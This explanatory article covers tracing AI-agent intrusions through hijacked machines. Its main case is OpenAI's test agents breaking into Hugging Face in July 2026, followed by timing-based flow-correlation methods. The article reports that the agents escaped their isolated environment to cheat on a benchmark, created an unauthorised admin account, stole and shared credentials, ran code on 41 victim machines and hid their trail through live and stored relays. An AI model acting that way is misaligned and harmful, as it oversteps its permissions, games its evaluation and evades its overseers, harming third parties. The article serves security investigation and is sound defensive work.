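# Tracing an AI agent's actions back through hijacked machines

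## What has to be established to trace an agent through hijacked machines?

In computer security, attribution means finding out who or what is responsible for an intrusion. It is much harder when the intruder goes through other people's computers before reaching the victim. Suppose an AI agent (a language model inside software that lets it run commands and read the results) starts on machine A. It breaks into machine B, logs in from there to machine C, and from C breaks into machine D. The owner of D checks the logs and finds connections from C, which might be a home router or a server at a firm that has noticed nothing wrong. The logs don't contain A's address or the name of any model.

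B and C are stepping stones, hijacked machines that an intruder uses to pass traffic on to the next machine. The connections from A to B, B to C and C to D form a connection chain. Both terms come from research on human hackers, though Zhang and Paxson's definition of a chain in *Detecting Stepping Stones* (2000) already allowed for "a person (or a program)" logging in.

Most hacking groups linked to China now route their activity through large networks of hijacked devices, mainly home and small-office routers, according to *Defending against China-nexus covert networks of compromised devices* (2026), an advisory from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and agencies in nine other countries. One such network, Raptor Train, infected more than 200,000 devices in 2024. Traffic enters through one device, crosses several more and exits from one that is usually in the same region as the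 target, so the victim may see only what looks like an ordinary local broadband connection. Several groups may share one network, and some networks also have legitimate customers.

### Why the address leads only to the last machine

Data crosses the internet in packets, and each packet carries a destination address and a source address. Routers, the machines that forward packets, use only the destination, so a sender can forge the source. *Untangling Attribution* (Clark and Landau, 2010) cites an experiment in which nearly a third of internet customers could have done this undetected. But replies go to the source address, so a forger never receives them. Breaking into a computer nearly always takes a two-way exchange, so Clark and Landau consider source addresses a better starting point than their reputation suggests.

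The address that D sees is therefore probably C's genuine address. A sends packets to B, where software reads them and sends new packets to C under B's own address. C does the same towards D, so no packet travels from A to D. IP traceback techniques reconstruct the route a packet took, but Wang points out in *The Loop Fallacy and Serialization in Tracing Intrusion Connections through Stepping Stones* (2004) that they take the victim back only one machine and cannot show who is behind it. Better traceback would not help, because the packets that reach D start at C, the last stepping stone.

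Even the step from C's address to C itself can fail. *Attribution of Malicious Cyber Incidents* (Lin, 2016) describes a hypothetical attack on a US Defense Department computer in San Francisco, routed through an 84-year-old woman's home computer in Arkansas. Her internet provider may keep records of which customer had which address for only a short time, or it may share one address among many customers. If the record exists, investigators can get a warrant, examine her computer and perhaps find malware that contacts an address in Greece. They then have to start again with a different owner under a different country's law.

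### Four links to prove

Reaching the party behind an agent takes four findings, each with its own evidence:

1. The traffic that reached D from C began at A.
2. A particular run produced that traffic. A run is one execution of an agent on one task, with its own log of model calls and tool actions.
3. A particular model chose the actions in that run.
4. A particular customer account, or a particular laboratory, put that model to work.

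For human intruders, Lin similarly separates the machine, the person at the keyboard and the party ultimately responsible, and he argues that identifying one does not necessarily identify the next. In his example, the computer is in Greece and its user is George, a Chinese citizen in a Russian crime group whose boss is friends with a Russian intelligence officer. Investigators who find the computer have not proved that George was typing, since someone could have stolen his login. Even if they prove it was him, they still have to establish whether he acted for himself, the gang or a government.

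The gaps are slightly different for agents. Machine A may host hundreds of runs at once, or it may be only the gateway through which runs on other machines reach the internet, in which case its address can't distinguish between them. A single operation can also involve more than one model. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) mentions a lone operator who used both Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to compromise several Mexican government bodies.

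A popular model has many users. *Synthetic APTs* (2026), a study that set AI attackers against AI defenders on test networks, reports that agents with the same model and tools leave identical traces, down to the scan patterns and command sequences. So an investigator who correctly identifies the model from its behaviour at D still doesn't know which customer was using it.

Investigators do not have to prove the links in order. When a company hosts the model, the agent's software normally contacts that company directly, over a connection separate from the one that runs through B and C. If something the agent read on D turns up in the company's logs, the investigator can link D to an account without identifying A or B. Chocron and colleagues propose this route. It still leaves a gap, because the account holder may have lost control of the account, as with George's stolen login.

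### Matching one connection with another

To find A through the network, an investigator has to show that the connection into a stepping stone and the connection out of it carry the same activity. According to Wang, the earliest systems for this tracked users' logins from host to host, using records kept on the stepping stones. An intruder with full control of a machine can delete or forge those records. Zhang and Paxson credit a 1995 paper by Staniford-Chen and Heberlein with first addressing the stepping-stone problem. The paper's method compared the contents of connections as they crossed the network, using summaries such as how often each character appeared in a given period. Whatever the intruder typed at A had to pass through every connection in the chain, so the summaries should roughly agree.

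Encryption put an end to that. SSH, the standard program for logging in to a remote machine, encrypts each connection separately, so the same command looks different going into B and coming out. An observer can still see the flow, which is the sequence of packets in one network connection, with their times, sizes and directions. Flow correlation means deciding whether two flows seen at different points carry the same activity. Zhang and Paxson did this in 2000 using the pauses in people's typing. Researchers are still working on it, now with neural networks, as in *Tracing the Chain* (Mathews, Wright and Hopper, 2026).

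Even a perfect method for matching related connections would not show their order. If the intruder passed through the same machine twice, two connections lead back from it, and investigators who cannot see the rest of the chain cannot tell which one points to the source. Wang calls this problem the loop fallacy and proves that investigators can recover the order, even without synchronised clocks, if they know which incoming connection fed which outgoing one at each stepping stone.

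All this assumes a live relay, in which B forwards traffic more or less as it arrives. In a stored relay, one party leaves data on a shared service and another collects it later, with no continuous connection between them. Because an hour or a day may pass in between, the investigator has no pair of flows to match and depends on the service's record of who wrote the data and who read it. Zhang and Paxson designed their method for interactive logins and left other kinds of relay to future work. This gap matters for tracing agents because they have used both kinds of relay. When agents under test at OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, in July 2026, they used a hijacked container as a live relay and a storage account as a stored one, according to OpenAI's technical report on the incident (2026).

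Any matching method makes mistakes, and two rates describe its accuracy. The true positive rate is the share of related pairs of flows that the method flags. The false positive rate is the share of unrelated pairs that it wrongly flags. To judge how far to trust a particular match, an investigator also needs the base rate, which is the share of all examined pairs that are related. Mathews and colleagues imagine a network gateway that sees a million pairs of connections an hour, of which ten belong to a real chain. When related pairs are that rare, a method that seldom errs on any single pair can produce far more false matches than true ones.

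Correctly matched connections can also be legitimate. Zhang and Paxson found more than 100 stepping stones a day at the University of California at Berkeley alone, virtually all of them legitimate. They had expected that a stepping stone would usually indicate an intruder, and they came to call that expectation "woefully optimistic". One user regularly logged in from Berkeley to a site in Asia and from there back to Berkeley, for no reason they could see. Investigating a known break-in is easier than watching a whole network, because one connection in the pair is already known to be hostile and only connections into C at around the right time could be the other.

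### Who holds the records

Where the model runs strongly affects how many of the four links an investigator can hope to prove. D's owner always has the record of what happened on D, and the owners of B and C have whatever those machines logged. Who holds the other records depends on the situation. In the table, the provider is the company that hosts a model and logs calls to it, and the operator is the person or organisation that deploys the agent. The harness is the software around the model that gives it tools, memory and a loop in which to act.

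| Where the model runs | Model calls | Harness logs and tool actions | Identity behind the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| On a provider's servers | Provider | Operator | Provider, if the account details are true |
| Inside a laboratory's own research systems | Laboratory | Laboratory | Laboratory |
| On hardware the operator controls | Operator | Operator | Operator |

Agents usually run on hosted models, which leaves the evidence divided between the provider and the victim. Chocron and colleagues assume that the provider keeps, for a limited time, a record of each call's input, output, time, session and account. The provider cannot see what the agent's tools then do. The victim can see those actions and their source addresses, but not the session or account behind them. The same is true of openly published models if the operator reaches them through a hosting company, such as OpenRouter or Fireworks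 AI.

A laboratory testing its own model is potentially in the best position to trace an agent, because it can hold the evidence for every link except the path through outside machines. This depends on its records distinguishing one run from another. At OpenAI, many research workloads shared a single credential for the internal software server that the agents used to reach the internet, so the credential alone could not identify a run. A laboratory also has to know that there is something to look for. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports more than 17,000 recorded events from the attack, but the link to OpenAI became firm only when the two companies compared their findings.

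Privately run models are the worst case for an investigator, because the operator downloads a model, runs it on its own machines and can delete every log. Identifying the model helps little, since anyone could have downloaded it. Chocron and colleagues exclude agents that run on such models from their scheme. Investigators are left with the trail through the hijacked machines, plus the contents of A if the police can seize it.

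Chocron and colleagues argue that serious attackers will mostly stay with hosted models because those are the most capable, and they cite a suspected Chinese state-sponsored group that used Claude Code against roughly thirty targets. That seems right for now, but the argument gets weaker as the models people can run privately become good enough for such attacks.

### What agents add to an old problem

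Chocron and colleagues acknowledge that victims of human intruders also can't tell who is responsible from what they see, and that existing methods can identify the responsible party in individual cases. They worry about the number of cases, because each needs its own investigation across several organisations. One operator can run many agents at once, and a single task can spawn several more, all working faster than people can piece the evidence together.

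Agents running in parallel can share what they learn, as OpenAI's did with stolen credentials, so the run that broke into D may have used a password that another run found the day before. Tracing the traffic back to one run would then miss the other run's role in the break-in. Investigators also lose some of the clues they could use to identify a person. Lin notes that someone's typing rhythm may be enough to identify them, but an agent that sends whole commands from a program has no such rhythm.

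The hardest change concerns intent. Lin writes that attribution usually becomes a concern once investigators have decided that an incident was foul play, and that it mostly excludes accidents. But an agent can do something that looks exactly like a deliberate attack when no human intended one. OpenAI describes its models' actions against Hugging Face as an unintended by-product of their attempts to solve test problems. Chocron and colleagues give more ordinary examples, such as a badly configured price-monitoring agent that overwhelms another company's service, or a browsing agent that obeys an instruction planted on a web page and starts sending out data. In such cases, the four links together lead to the party that deployed the agent, which is also best placed to stop it and preserve its logs, but they don't establish how much that party is to blame. Lin had already said that, for attacks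 by humans, naming the party ultimately responsible is largely a matter of law, policy and politics.

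## How were the agents that broke into Hugging Face identified in July 2026?

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents under test at OpenAI broke into Hugging Face's production systems. OpenAI did not know about the break-in, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), and Hugging Face could see that it had been attacked but not who was running the attacker. It announced the intrusion on 16 July without naming a culprit or a model. Four days later, the two companies traced the attack to OpenAI's agents, almost by accident. OpenAI had found stolen Hugging Face credentials while investigating something else and asked Hugging Face to replace them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them because its attacker had taken them.

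The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can find and exploit software flaws. OpenAI ran it with some safeguards switched off, in an environment it meant to be isolated. Agents in several runs guessed that Hugging Face might host solutions or other material that would help them cheat, and went looking for it. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 700 agents joined the attack.

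### The route to Hugging Face

These agents could choose among relays instead of using a single chain of machines, and they could send a command through one relay and collect the answer from another.

| Place | Who it belonged to | What the agents used it for | Kind of relay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation containers | OpenAI | Running their own commands | None (start of the route) |
| Artifactory, a server for software packages | OpenAI | Reaching the internet and leaving each other messages | Live and stored |
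| Container hosted on Modal | A Modal customer | Launching the attack and forwarding requests | Live |
| Storage account at "Organization 1" | A user of that service | Keeping credentials, attack code and results | Stored |
| Public web services | Various companies | Passing on requests, code and results | Live and stored |
| Public datasets | Hugging Face (as host) | Sending commands and collecting output | Stored |
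| Dataset-processing machines | Hugging Face | Running commands inside the victim's network | None (end of the route) |

OpenAI gave each run its own container, an isolated workspace for the agent's commands. The containers had no direct internet access, but they could reach Artifactory, which the agents used to fetch things from the internet. On 9 July the agents also took over a container belonging to a customer of Modal, a cloud computing company. That container ran an application for CyberGym, another cybersecurity benchmark, and anyone on the internet could use the application without logging in. Modal has confirmed that the agents did not compromise its own platform.

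OpenAI uses the name Organization 1 for a company it does not identify. The agents found a login for one of the company's users in a public archive of leaked text, and from 9 to 13 July they kept stolen credentials and attack code in that user's account.

Public web services made the trail harder to follow. In one case the agents had a website-screenshot service load a page that requested data from Hugging Face, then read the data from the screenshot. Hugging Face's logs would presumably have shown the request coming from the screenshot company. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, an outside summary of Hugging Face's findings, also lists text-sharing sites, file-sharing sites and more than a hundred single-use addresses at a service that records web requests. The agents never set up their own server, so investigators could not look up who had rented one.

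Once the agents could run commands on Hugging Face's machines, they no longer had to connect to those machines directly. One agent wrote a control script for the hijacked machines. Every five seconds, the script fetched a file of commands from a public Hugging Face dataset, ran any new ones and uploaded the output to the same dataset. By OpenAI's count, its agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's dataset-processing machines.

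This mailbox was a stored relay. Someone watching a hijacked machine would have seen it connecting out to Hugging Face's website. The script set the five-second rhythm, so it would have continued even if every agent had stopped work. The website's record of who wrote and read the files could also mislead investigators, because the agents had collected the credentials of 14 Hugging Face users from a public dataset. An upload made with one of those credentials would lead investigators to the person who had leaked it.

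The run that read the output was also not necessarily the one that gave the commands. On the evening of 11 July, one run read four result files from a public dataset without connecting to the machines that produced them.

### What OpenAI had already seen

OpenAI had been getting signs of trouble for weeks. On 12 May, during a training run, an agent left a note on Artifactory asking whether any other agent had a file it needed. Other agents found such notes and added their own, so Artifactory became a message board. By 26 May, agents were using Artifactory to get onto the internet. Around that time, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and noticed some of the forbidden internet access.

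On 27 June, a security monitoring tool alerted OpenAI that something was scanning for open ports on its research network. Staff traced the activity to an ExploitGym evaluation and saw that its agents were using Artifactory as a message board and as a way into other systems. They decided the evaluation did not have to stop.

The agents then kept Artifactory so busy that it failed late on 4 July. While restoring it the next day, responders found add-ons that could run commands and an unauthorised administrator account. They took Artifactory offline, revoked the agents' credentials and rebuilt the server. Cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet within about a day.

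Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on, and OpenAI concedes that some of them "could have triggered an earlier response". In the June episode, responders correctly connected suspicious traffic with a particular evaluation, which Hugging Face would be unable to do three weeks later, but they judged that it was not dangerous enough to stop. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet understand that the message board existed or why it mattered.

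Credentials were also a poor way to tell one run from another. Many research workloads shared a single Artifactory credential, which OpenAI had issued so that they could download packages. Agents used it to obtain administrator access, and they shared other credentials on the message board, so a credential stolen by one run could soon be in use by several others. OpenAI lists "insufficient attribution" of models' network activity among the risks that its network controls were meant to reduce.

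OpenAI removed the shared credential from new workloads during the rebuild on 5 and 6 July, before the attack on Hugging Face began, but this did not give each run its own identity on the server. In *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, Willison (2026) summarises OpenAI's August talk at the Black Hat security conference. He reports that the message board that agents set up on 8 July used a part of Artifactory that required no login. OpenAI also records that on 9 July the server issued anonymous access tokens valid for a year. Some of the agents' activity on Artifactory during the attack therefore carried even less identifying information than before.

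### What Hugging Face knew by 16 July

According to noze, several of Hugging Face's security systems picked up parts of the attack, but the alerts were not given a high enough priority and were not linked to one another while the attack was under way. Hugging Face eventually detected the attack with the help of language models that sort through security alerts, and then cut off the attacker's network access. The last attacker action it recovered dates from 14:14 UTC on 13 July.

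While shutting the attack down, Hugging Face's staff retrieved some of the agents' logs from the container on Modal. These logs were the main source for the company's reconstruction, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (Hugging Face, 2026), published on 27 July. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, by the security writer Bruce Schneier (2026), reprinted its summary. The investigators recovered about 17,600 actions, the first at 02:28 UTC on 9 July, and grouped them into about 6,280 clusters. They matched the actions to shell commands (typed instructions to a computer) and then to Hugging Face's own records from its data-processing machines and public interface.

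Hugging Face's animated replay, *Anatomy of a frontier-lab agent intrusion*, puts the exact total at 17,613 actions. noze reports 1,135 actions on 10 July, when the agents were mostly looking around, and 7,677 on 11 July, when they got in. These figures cover only what Hugging Face could recover from the logs, which came from one relay. The agents had other relays, so the real number of actions was probably higher.

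Much of the material was unreadable at first because the agents had cut their data into pieces, compressed it and scrambled it with a key. An ordinary search of the logs found only a quarter of the stolen secrets, and investigators found the rest after working out the key.

Hugging Face used AI models to reconstruct the agents' actions because there were so many that doing it by hand was "impractical", according to a company passage quoted by skybrian in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*. Its staff first tried leading models through their makers' paid services. The requests contained large amounts of real attack code, and the providers' safeguards blocked them because the safeguards could not tell an investigator from an attacker. noze names the models as Claude Opus and Fable.

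The staff instead used GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that anyone can download, and ran it on Hugging Face's own computers. Hugging Face says the analysis took hours rather than the usual days. Because the model ran locally, neither the attacker's data nor the stolen credentials in it had to leave the company.

By 16 July, Hugging Face had a good idea of what the attacker had done. It said the attacker was an autonomous agent system, apparently built on a harness for security research, which was a good guess, since the agents were taking a security test. But Hugging Face could not tell which model the system used. It suggested either a commercial model that someone had tricked into ignoring its rules or an unrestricted model that anyone could download. Both guesses were wrong, since the models were OpenAI's own, running inside OpenAI with reduced safeguards. A detailed record of the attacker's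 commands, taken from the last relay before the victim, had not been enough to identify the model or the organisation running it.

Hugging Face also reported the attack to the police. As far as it knew, it was the victim of a crime by someone it could not identify.

### How OpenAI made the connection

On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data, with no idea that it might be responsible. (Willison dates the contact to 16 July, based on the Black Hat talk, but OpenAI's later written report gives 17 July.) By then OpenAI had known for almost two weeks that ExploitGym agents had taken over one of its servers, and Hugging Face had just described an autonomous attacker that looked like a security-research system. The people who knew about the server may not have been the ones who contacted Hugging Face.

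The alert that led to the agents' identification came at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, when OpenAI's monitoring tool detected unusual activity involving accounts that belonged to Artifactory. Responders linked the activity to ExploitGym and began stopping the active runs at 17:37. They had no reason yet to connect it with Hugging Face. Agents were now attacking OpenAI's own research systems, and OpenAI describes these attacks as separate from the events that led to the Hugging Face break-in. One of the runs that day used another unreleased model, which had found a signing key and other material that earlier agents had left in Artifactory's storage.

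The responders then followed the evidence backwards:

1. They found that an earlier ExploitGym run had involved a file stored publicly at Organization 1, and had ended with agents sending a secret Artifactory key to an outside site.
2. The file led them to a single Organization 1 account, which the agents had been using as a store for their attacks.
3. Among the files preserved from that account, they found credentials for Hugging Face.
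4. On 20 July they contacted Hugging Face so that it could replace the credentials.

Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them while responding to the attack. It also reported that its investigation had found the hostname (network name) of OpenAI's Artifactory server and the same Organization 1 account. OpenAI concluded that its agents had probably carried out the attack and announced this publicly on 21 July.

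The announcement changed how Hugging Face saw the attack. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reported that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, said he strongly believed OpenAI had no malicious intent. It was not clear that day whether Hugging Face would withdraw its police complaint.

The alert at OpenAI came nearly six days after the last action that Hugging Face recovered. If agents had not gone on to attack OpenAI's own systems, there would have been no alert, and connecting the break-in to OpenAI might have taken much longer. Hugging Face had OpenAI's hostname in its evidence and might have made the connection on its own, but OpenAI does not say when Hugging Face found the hostname or whether anyone there had recognised it.

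### How much the three clues proved

The credentials were the first clue but also the weakest. OpenAI writes only that they made it "possible" that the companies were investigating the same incident. Some of the credentials its agents held belonged to ordinary users and had been publicly exposed, so an unrelated attacker could have found them too. Others came from inside Hugging Face's production machines, and a match on one of those would be much stronger evidence of a link. OpenAI does not specify which kind the two matching credentials were.

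The Organization 1 account has a similar problem, because its login was also public. But it's unlikely that an unrelated attacker used the same obscure account against the same victim in the same week.

The hostname was more specific than either, since it named a server inside OpenAI's research environment. An attacker who knew the name could have planted it to frame OpenAI, but that would not explain why OpenAI's investigators had found Hugging Face's credentials in an account that OpenAI's agents were using. The match was convincing mainly because the two companies had gathered their evidence separately, each while investigating its own incident.

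Comparing the timing of connections seems to have played no part in the identification, since neither OpenAI nor the accounts of Hugging Face's investigation mention it. Hugging Face checked its network flow logs, but noze mentions them only as evidence that the attacker had not copied an internal database in bulk.

Timing would have been difficult to use here anyway. If someone had been recording traffic on both sides, it might have linked OpenAI's network to the container on Modal while an agent was sending live commands. But it could not have linked an agent to commands that sat in a dataset until a script collected them.

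The two companies' accounts differ even on the times of major events. According to noze's summary of Hugging Face's timeline, the agents were running commands with full administrator rights on the outside container from 04:01 UTC on 9 July. OpenAI's first record of any code running there is from 08:30, and its first confirmed administrator access is from 11:34. OpenAI's records may not include the earlier activity, but an investigator matching the two sets of logs by time alone would have had to explain a gap of several hours.

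Outsiders later found similar evidence in public records. Swarm traces' *Revealing the details of how OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face* describes a September 2026 investigation that began when the founders of a startup called Parse learned that OpenAI's agents had tried to use their product. While searching records of scanned web addresses, the founders found odd links from a link-shortening service. Each link held a fragment of code and the identifier of the next link. Joining one series of fragments gave them a program for scanning Hugging Face's internal network. Another series referred to OpenAI's internal Artifactory.

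The investigators then decoded more than 80,000 pieces of attack code and data. Hugging Face confirmed that these matched its own findings, although it had not known about this set of links. This suggests that the agents may have written OpenAI's hostname into their own code, which is one way it could have reached Hugging Face's evidence.

The links had been public since July, so in principle a stranger could have found OpenAI's server in them before either company made a public statement. But the investigators in September already knew that OpenAI was responsible and recognised what the reference to Artifactory meant. Their work confirms the attribution and adds a lot of detail, but it does not show that someone without that knowledge would have reached the same answer.

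### Which model did what

Once the companies knew that the agents were OpenAI's, the remaining question was which of OpenAI's models had done what. Hugging Face's evidence was not enough to answer it. The company's reconstruction refers to "the agent", as if there had been only one, and describes it as "driven by a combination of OpenAI models", which Hugging Face could have learned only from OpenAI.

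OpenAI attributes the agents' actions to two models, and most of them to an unreleased research model that it had trained for persistence and for working with other agents. Agents using this model found the 14 user credentials, took over the container on Modal and carried out the main break-in. They then got into Hugging Face's cloud accounts, private code and internal messaging.

The other model was GPT-5.6 Sol, a version of which OpenAI was already selling to customers. OpenAI describes its part as a handful of separate acts by different agents:

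- One checked that some exposed Hugging Face credentials worked and created a new repository.
- Another repeated a break-in method that an agent had already used, ran code on a different Hugging Face machine, and failed when it tried to get further.
- A third used a stolen credential to copy a few rows from a private dataset into a public one.
- A fourth took a credential from the message board and read ten protected rows of another dataset.
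- At Organization 1, one agent used the leaked login to add a label to some stored software.

OpenAI says it analysed the records of individual evaluation runs, but it does not explain how it matched each action at Hugging Face to a run. Each run's log contains the commands its agent gave, and OpenAI knows which model it assigned to that run. An investigator can therefore search the logs for the run that sent a particular request, even when the request was made through shared or anonymous access.

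The agents built on each other's work, so the division between them is less tidy than it looks in the list. The agent that read the ten protected rows used a credential it had not stolen itself. On 11 July one agent confirmed that a method for running commands on Hugging Face's machines would work but did not use it, and an agent first used it soon afterwards. OpenAI can record who carried out each step, but the theft of the ten rows still depended on at least two runs. OpenAI also does not divide the 41 machines between the models, and says only that agents using one or the other ran code on them.

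The answer made little practical difference to Hugging Face, since OpenAI was responsible for both models, but it helped OpenAI decide what to shut down. By 23 July, OpenAI had stopped all work involving the research model's family and locked away the models' weights, the learned numbers that make up a model. Six days later, it found another version of the model still running with little traffic and shut that down too.

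## How can encrypted connections be matched by their timing?

Without shared clues like those OpenAI and Hugging Face had, investigators may have to work from the traffic. Suppose they have reached C, the last stepping stone, and know which of its outgoing connections carried the attack on D. They need to find the incoming connection that controlled that outgoing connection, which would lead them to B.

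Encryption makes it impossible to compare the contents of the two connections. According to *Non-blind watermarking of network flows* (2012), only packet sizes, counts and timings are left to compare, and even those change from one connection to the next. Software pads some packets, the sender retransmits packets the network loses, and jitter (variation in packet delays) shifts the timings.

A live relay has to forward packets quickly, so their timing stays similar enough from one connection to the next to help match them. If the intruder pauses for three seconds, every connection in the chain goes idle for about three seconds, however each one is encrypted.

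### Where the monitor has to be

Someone must have recorded both connections. The simplest place to record them is next to C, where a monitor can capture everything that enters and leaves the machine. Mathews and colleagues call this host mode. The monitor can be a separate device on the same local network, so it still works if the intruder has deleted C's own logs.

A monitor can also be placed at the edge of a network that contains C, an arrangement Mathews and colleagues call network mode. Zhang and Paxson put theirs on the link between a site and the internet. There it can match a connection entering the site with one leaving it, even if the intruder passed through several machines inside. They preferred this arrangement because an intruder can defeat a search for single relay machines by adding one more machine to the chain. But the monitor has far more pairs of connections to compare,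 and a site with several links to the internet needs a monitor on each.

The two recordings can also come from different places. Researchers have studied this mostly on Tor, a network that hides its users' addresses by passing their traffic through volunteers' computers, called relays. *RECTor* (2025) describes how an observer can watch both ends of a Tor connection, either by running many of the relays or by controlling large networks and exchange points that carry much of the internet's traffic. For a hijacked home router, the customer's internet provider is probably the only party that could see both sides.

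Most victims will ask for this evidence only after the attack. Zhang and Paxson describe a victim contacting the site that the attack came from, which then searches its stored traffic for the matching connection. The site must have kept packet headers for this search to work, but it doesn't need to keep what its users sent.

### Comparing when pauses end

Zhang and Paxson's method relies on the pauses in people's typing. About a quarter of keystrokes come at least half a second after the previous one, and 1.6% come after ten seconds or more. A login session therefore contains many pauses of very different lengths, and an unrelated session is unlikely to have them at the same moments.

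The method treats a connection as idle once it has carried no new data for half a second. The pause ends when new data appears. Zhang and Paxson compare only the ends of pauses, because a slow connection takes longer to finish sending the same data, so the beginnings may not line up. They apply these tests to each pair of connections:

1. Two pauses coincide if they end within 80 milliseconds of each other.
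2. The same connection must come first every time, since data that enters C has to arrive before it can leave.
3. Coincidences must make up at least 30% of the pauses on whichever connection had fewer.
4. At least two coincidences must come in a row if the monitor sees both sides of a single relay, or four if there may be other machines in between.
5. These consecutive coincidences must also make up at least 2% of the pauses, or 4% if there may be other machines in between. Otherwise, very long sessions would eventually match by chance.

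Two checks rule out some pairs of connections at the start. At the edge of a site, one connection in the pair should be going in and the other out. The connection nearer the intruder should also start first and finish last.

Here is an invented example, with a monitor next to C:

| Connection | When its pauses end (seconds) |
|---|---|
| B to C | 2.00, 5.30, 6.90, 11.40, 14.00 |
| C to D | 2.03, 5.34, 6.93, 11.55, 14.04 |
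| C to an unrelated machine | 1.20, 5.36, 8.10, 12.50 |

The first two connections differ by 30, 40, 30, 150 and 40 milliseconds. Congestion has pushed the fourth pause past the limit, but four of the five (80%) still coincide. The first three come in a row, and B's connection is always first, so the method reports a match. The unrelated connection has only one coincidence in four (25%), at 5.36 seconds, so it fails both the 30% test and the requirement for two in a row.

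Zhang and Paxson tested the method on recordings of Telnet, an older login program that sends text unencrypted, and a similar program. Because the text was readable, they could check the results by looking for lines that appeared in exactly two connections. Among 3,831 connections recorded in a day at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, text matching and inspection by hand found 23 stepping-stone pairs. The timing method found 21 of them and made no false matches. The two it missed lasted 15 and 34 seconds.

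Zhang and Paxson also used five and a half hours of traffic from the University of California at Berkeley, with 7,319 connections. Text matching found 47 pairs. The timing method found 74, including all but five of those 47. Zhang and Paxson inspected the other 32 and found that all were real.

Requiring consecutive coincidences was essential for avoiding false matches. When Zhang and Paxson looked for chains with possible hidden machines in the Berkeley traffic, requiring only one coincidence gave 2,486 false matches. Requiring two in a row gave 134, and requiring four gave none. They examined these settings on the same recording they used to measure accuracy, so the results might be worse on a new network.

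Regular traffic caused some of the mistakes in earlier versions. One user had two sessions open to the same machine, each running a mail program that sent a little data about once a second. The two rhythms drifted in and out of step, and whenever they were in step the sessions looked related.

### Comparing the gaps between packets

Zhang and Paxson's method compares the actual times of events, so if the two recordings come from different monitors, their clocks must agree to within a few hundredths of a second. Wang, Reeves and Wu avoided the need for matching clocks in *Inter-Packet Delay Based Correlation for Tracing Encrypted Connections Through Stepping Stones* (2002) by comparing the gaps between packets. Each monitor measures the gaps with its own clock, so it doesn't matter if one clock is an hour fast.

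They take a short run of gaps from each flow and pair them up. For each pair they note the smaller gap and the larger one, then divide the sum of the smaller gaps by the sum of the larger ones:

similarity = (sum of the smaller gaps) ÷ (sum of the larger gaps)

The similarity is 1 only if every gap is identical. Suppose the gaps going into C are 0.30, 1.20 and 0.50 seconds, and those coming out are 0.32, 1.15 and 0.50. The smaller gaps in each pair add up to 1.95 and the larger to 2.02, so the similarity is 1.95/2.02, or about 0.97. An unrelated flow with gaps of 0.90, 0.20 and 0.60 seconds would score only 0.37 against the gaps going into C.

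One packet entering a relay sometimes leaves as two, so the tenth gap between packets on one side may correspond to the eleventh on the other. Wang and colleagues therefore slide each run of gaps from one flow along the other until they find the best fit. If the flows are related, most runs should fit best at the same offset.

One test chain ran from a home computer in North Carolina to a university in California and back, through three stepping stones and about 10,000 kilometres of network. On similar chains, the method found all 15 related pairs with no false matches, using runs of 15 gaps between packets. It also made no false matches among 4,464 pairs that each combined a flow from those chains with one of 279 unrelated flows.

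The method did worse with steady streams. In another test, Wang and colleagues compared the 279 recorded flows with themselves, which should have been easy, but the method recognised only 76.7% of them at best. They suspected that some flows were large file transfers, with very short gaps that hardly varied. One stretch of such a flow looks much like any other, so there is no clear best fit. In the same test on 400 different SSH flows, the method recognised more than 97%.

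### Estimating how long the chain is

Some methods estimate how many machines are in the chain instead of matching two connections. These methods treat a long chain as suspicious because people seldom have a legitimate need to go through several machines. The estimate can help an investigator pick out a suspicious login or show that the trail continues past C, but it can't give the next address.

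The usual clue is the round-trip time, which is the time between sending a packet and receiving its reply. *A research survey in stepping-stone intrusion detection* describes an early method by Yung that compares two such times. When someone types a character, the next machine immediately acknowledges the packet, but the character appears on the screen only after the machine at the far end has echoed it back. If the acknowledgement takes 40 milliseconds and the echo takes 400, the ratio is 0.1, and there are probably several more machines beyond the next one.

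According to *An Effective Approach for Stepping-Stone Intrusion Detection Resistant to Intruders’ Chaff-Perturbation* (2023), Yung's method missed many long chains, its 2004 successor worked well only on local networks, and a later version of this approach had to capture a huge number of packets. The 2023 paper's method instead counts how often a new keystroke passes the returning echo of an earlier one. Echoes take longer to come back on a longer chain, so more keystrokes pass them.

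Yung's method also measures in the wrong direction for a victim, from the monitor to the far end of the chain. The victim, D, is already at the far end, and the unknown is how much of the chain lies behind C. When D sends something to C, C acknowledges it, but A sends no automatic reply.

*Detecting Stepping-Stone Intruders with Long Connection Chains* (Ding, Hausknecht and colleagues, 2009) proposes a way around this that uses the pauses between a person's commands. People often wait for a command's output before typing the next command. When they do, the time between D sending the output and receiving the next keystroke includes a full trip to A and back, plus the time the person takes to start typing. Ding and colleagues estimated the person's delay from their typing speed and subtracted it.

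Ding and colleagues compared 15 long chains with 15 short ones, and a threshold set between the two groups classified 13 of each correctly. When they raised the threshold enough to avoid flagging any short chain, they detected only 8 of the long ones. All the data came from four users, and they say their estimates are not valid if a program enters the commands.

The method doesn't work for agents because D can't separate the network delay from the time the model takes to choose its next command. Ding and colleagues estimate that a chain of ten fast machines adds about 400 milliseconds to each exchange. The model may take several seconds, and that time varies. Counting crossed packets has a similar problem, because an agent that sends a complete command and waits for the output produces few crossings, however long the chain is.

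### Learning what related flows look like

Early matching methods used rules that researchers worked out by hand. ESPRESSO instead learns how to compare connections from thousands of examples. Researchers first built it for Tor, and in 2026 Mathews and colleagues adapted it to stepping stones.

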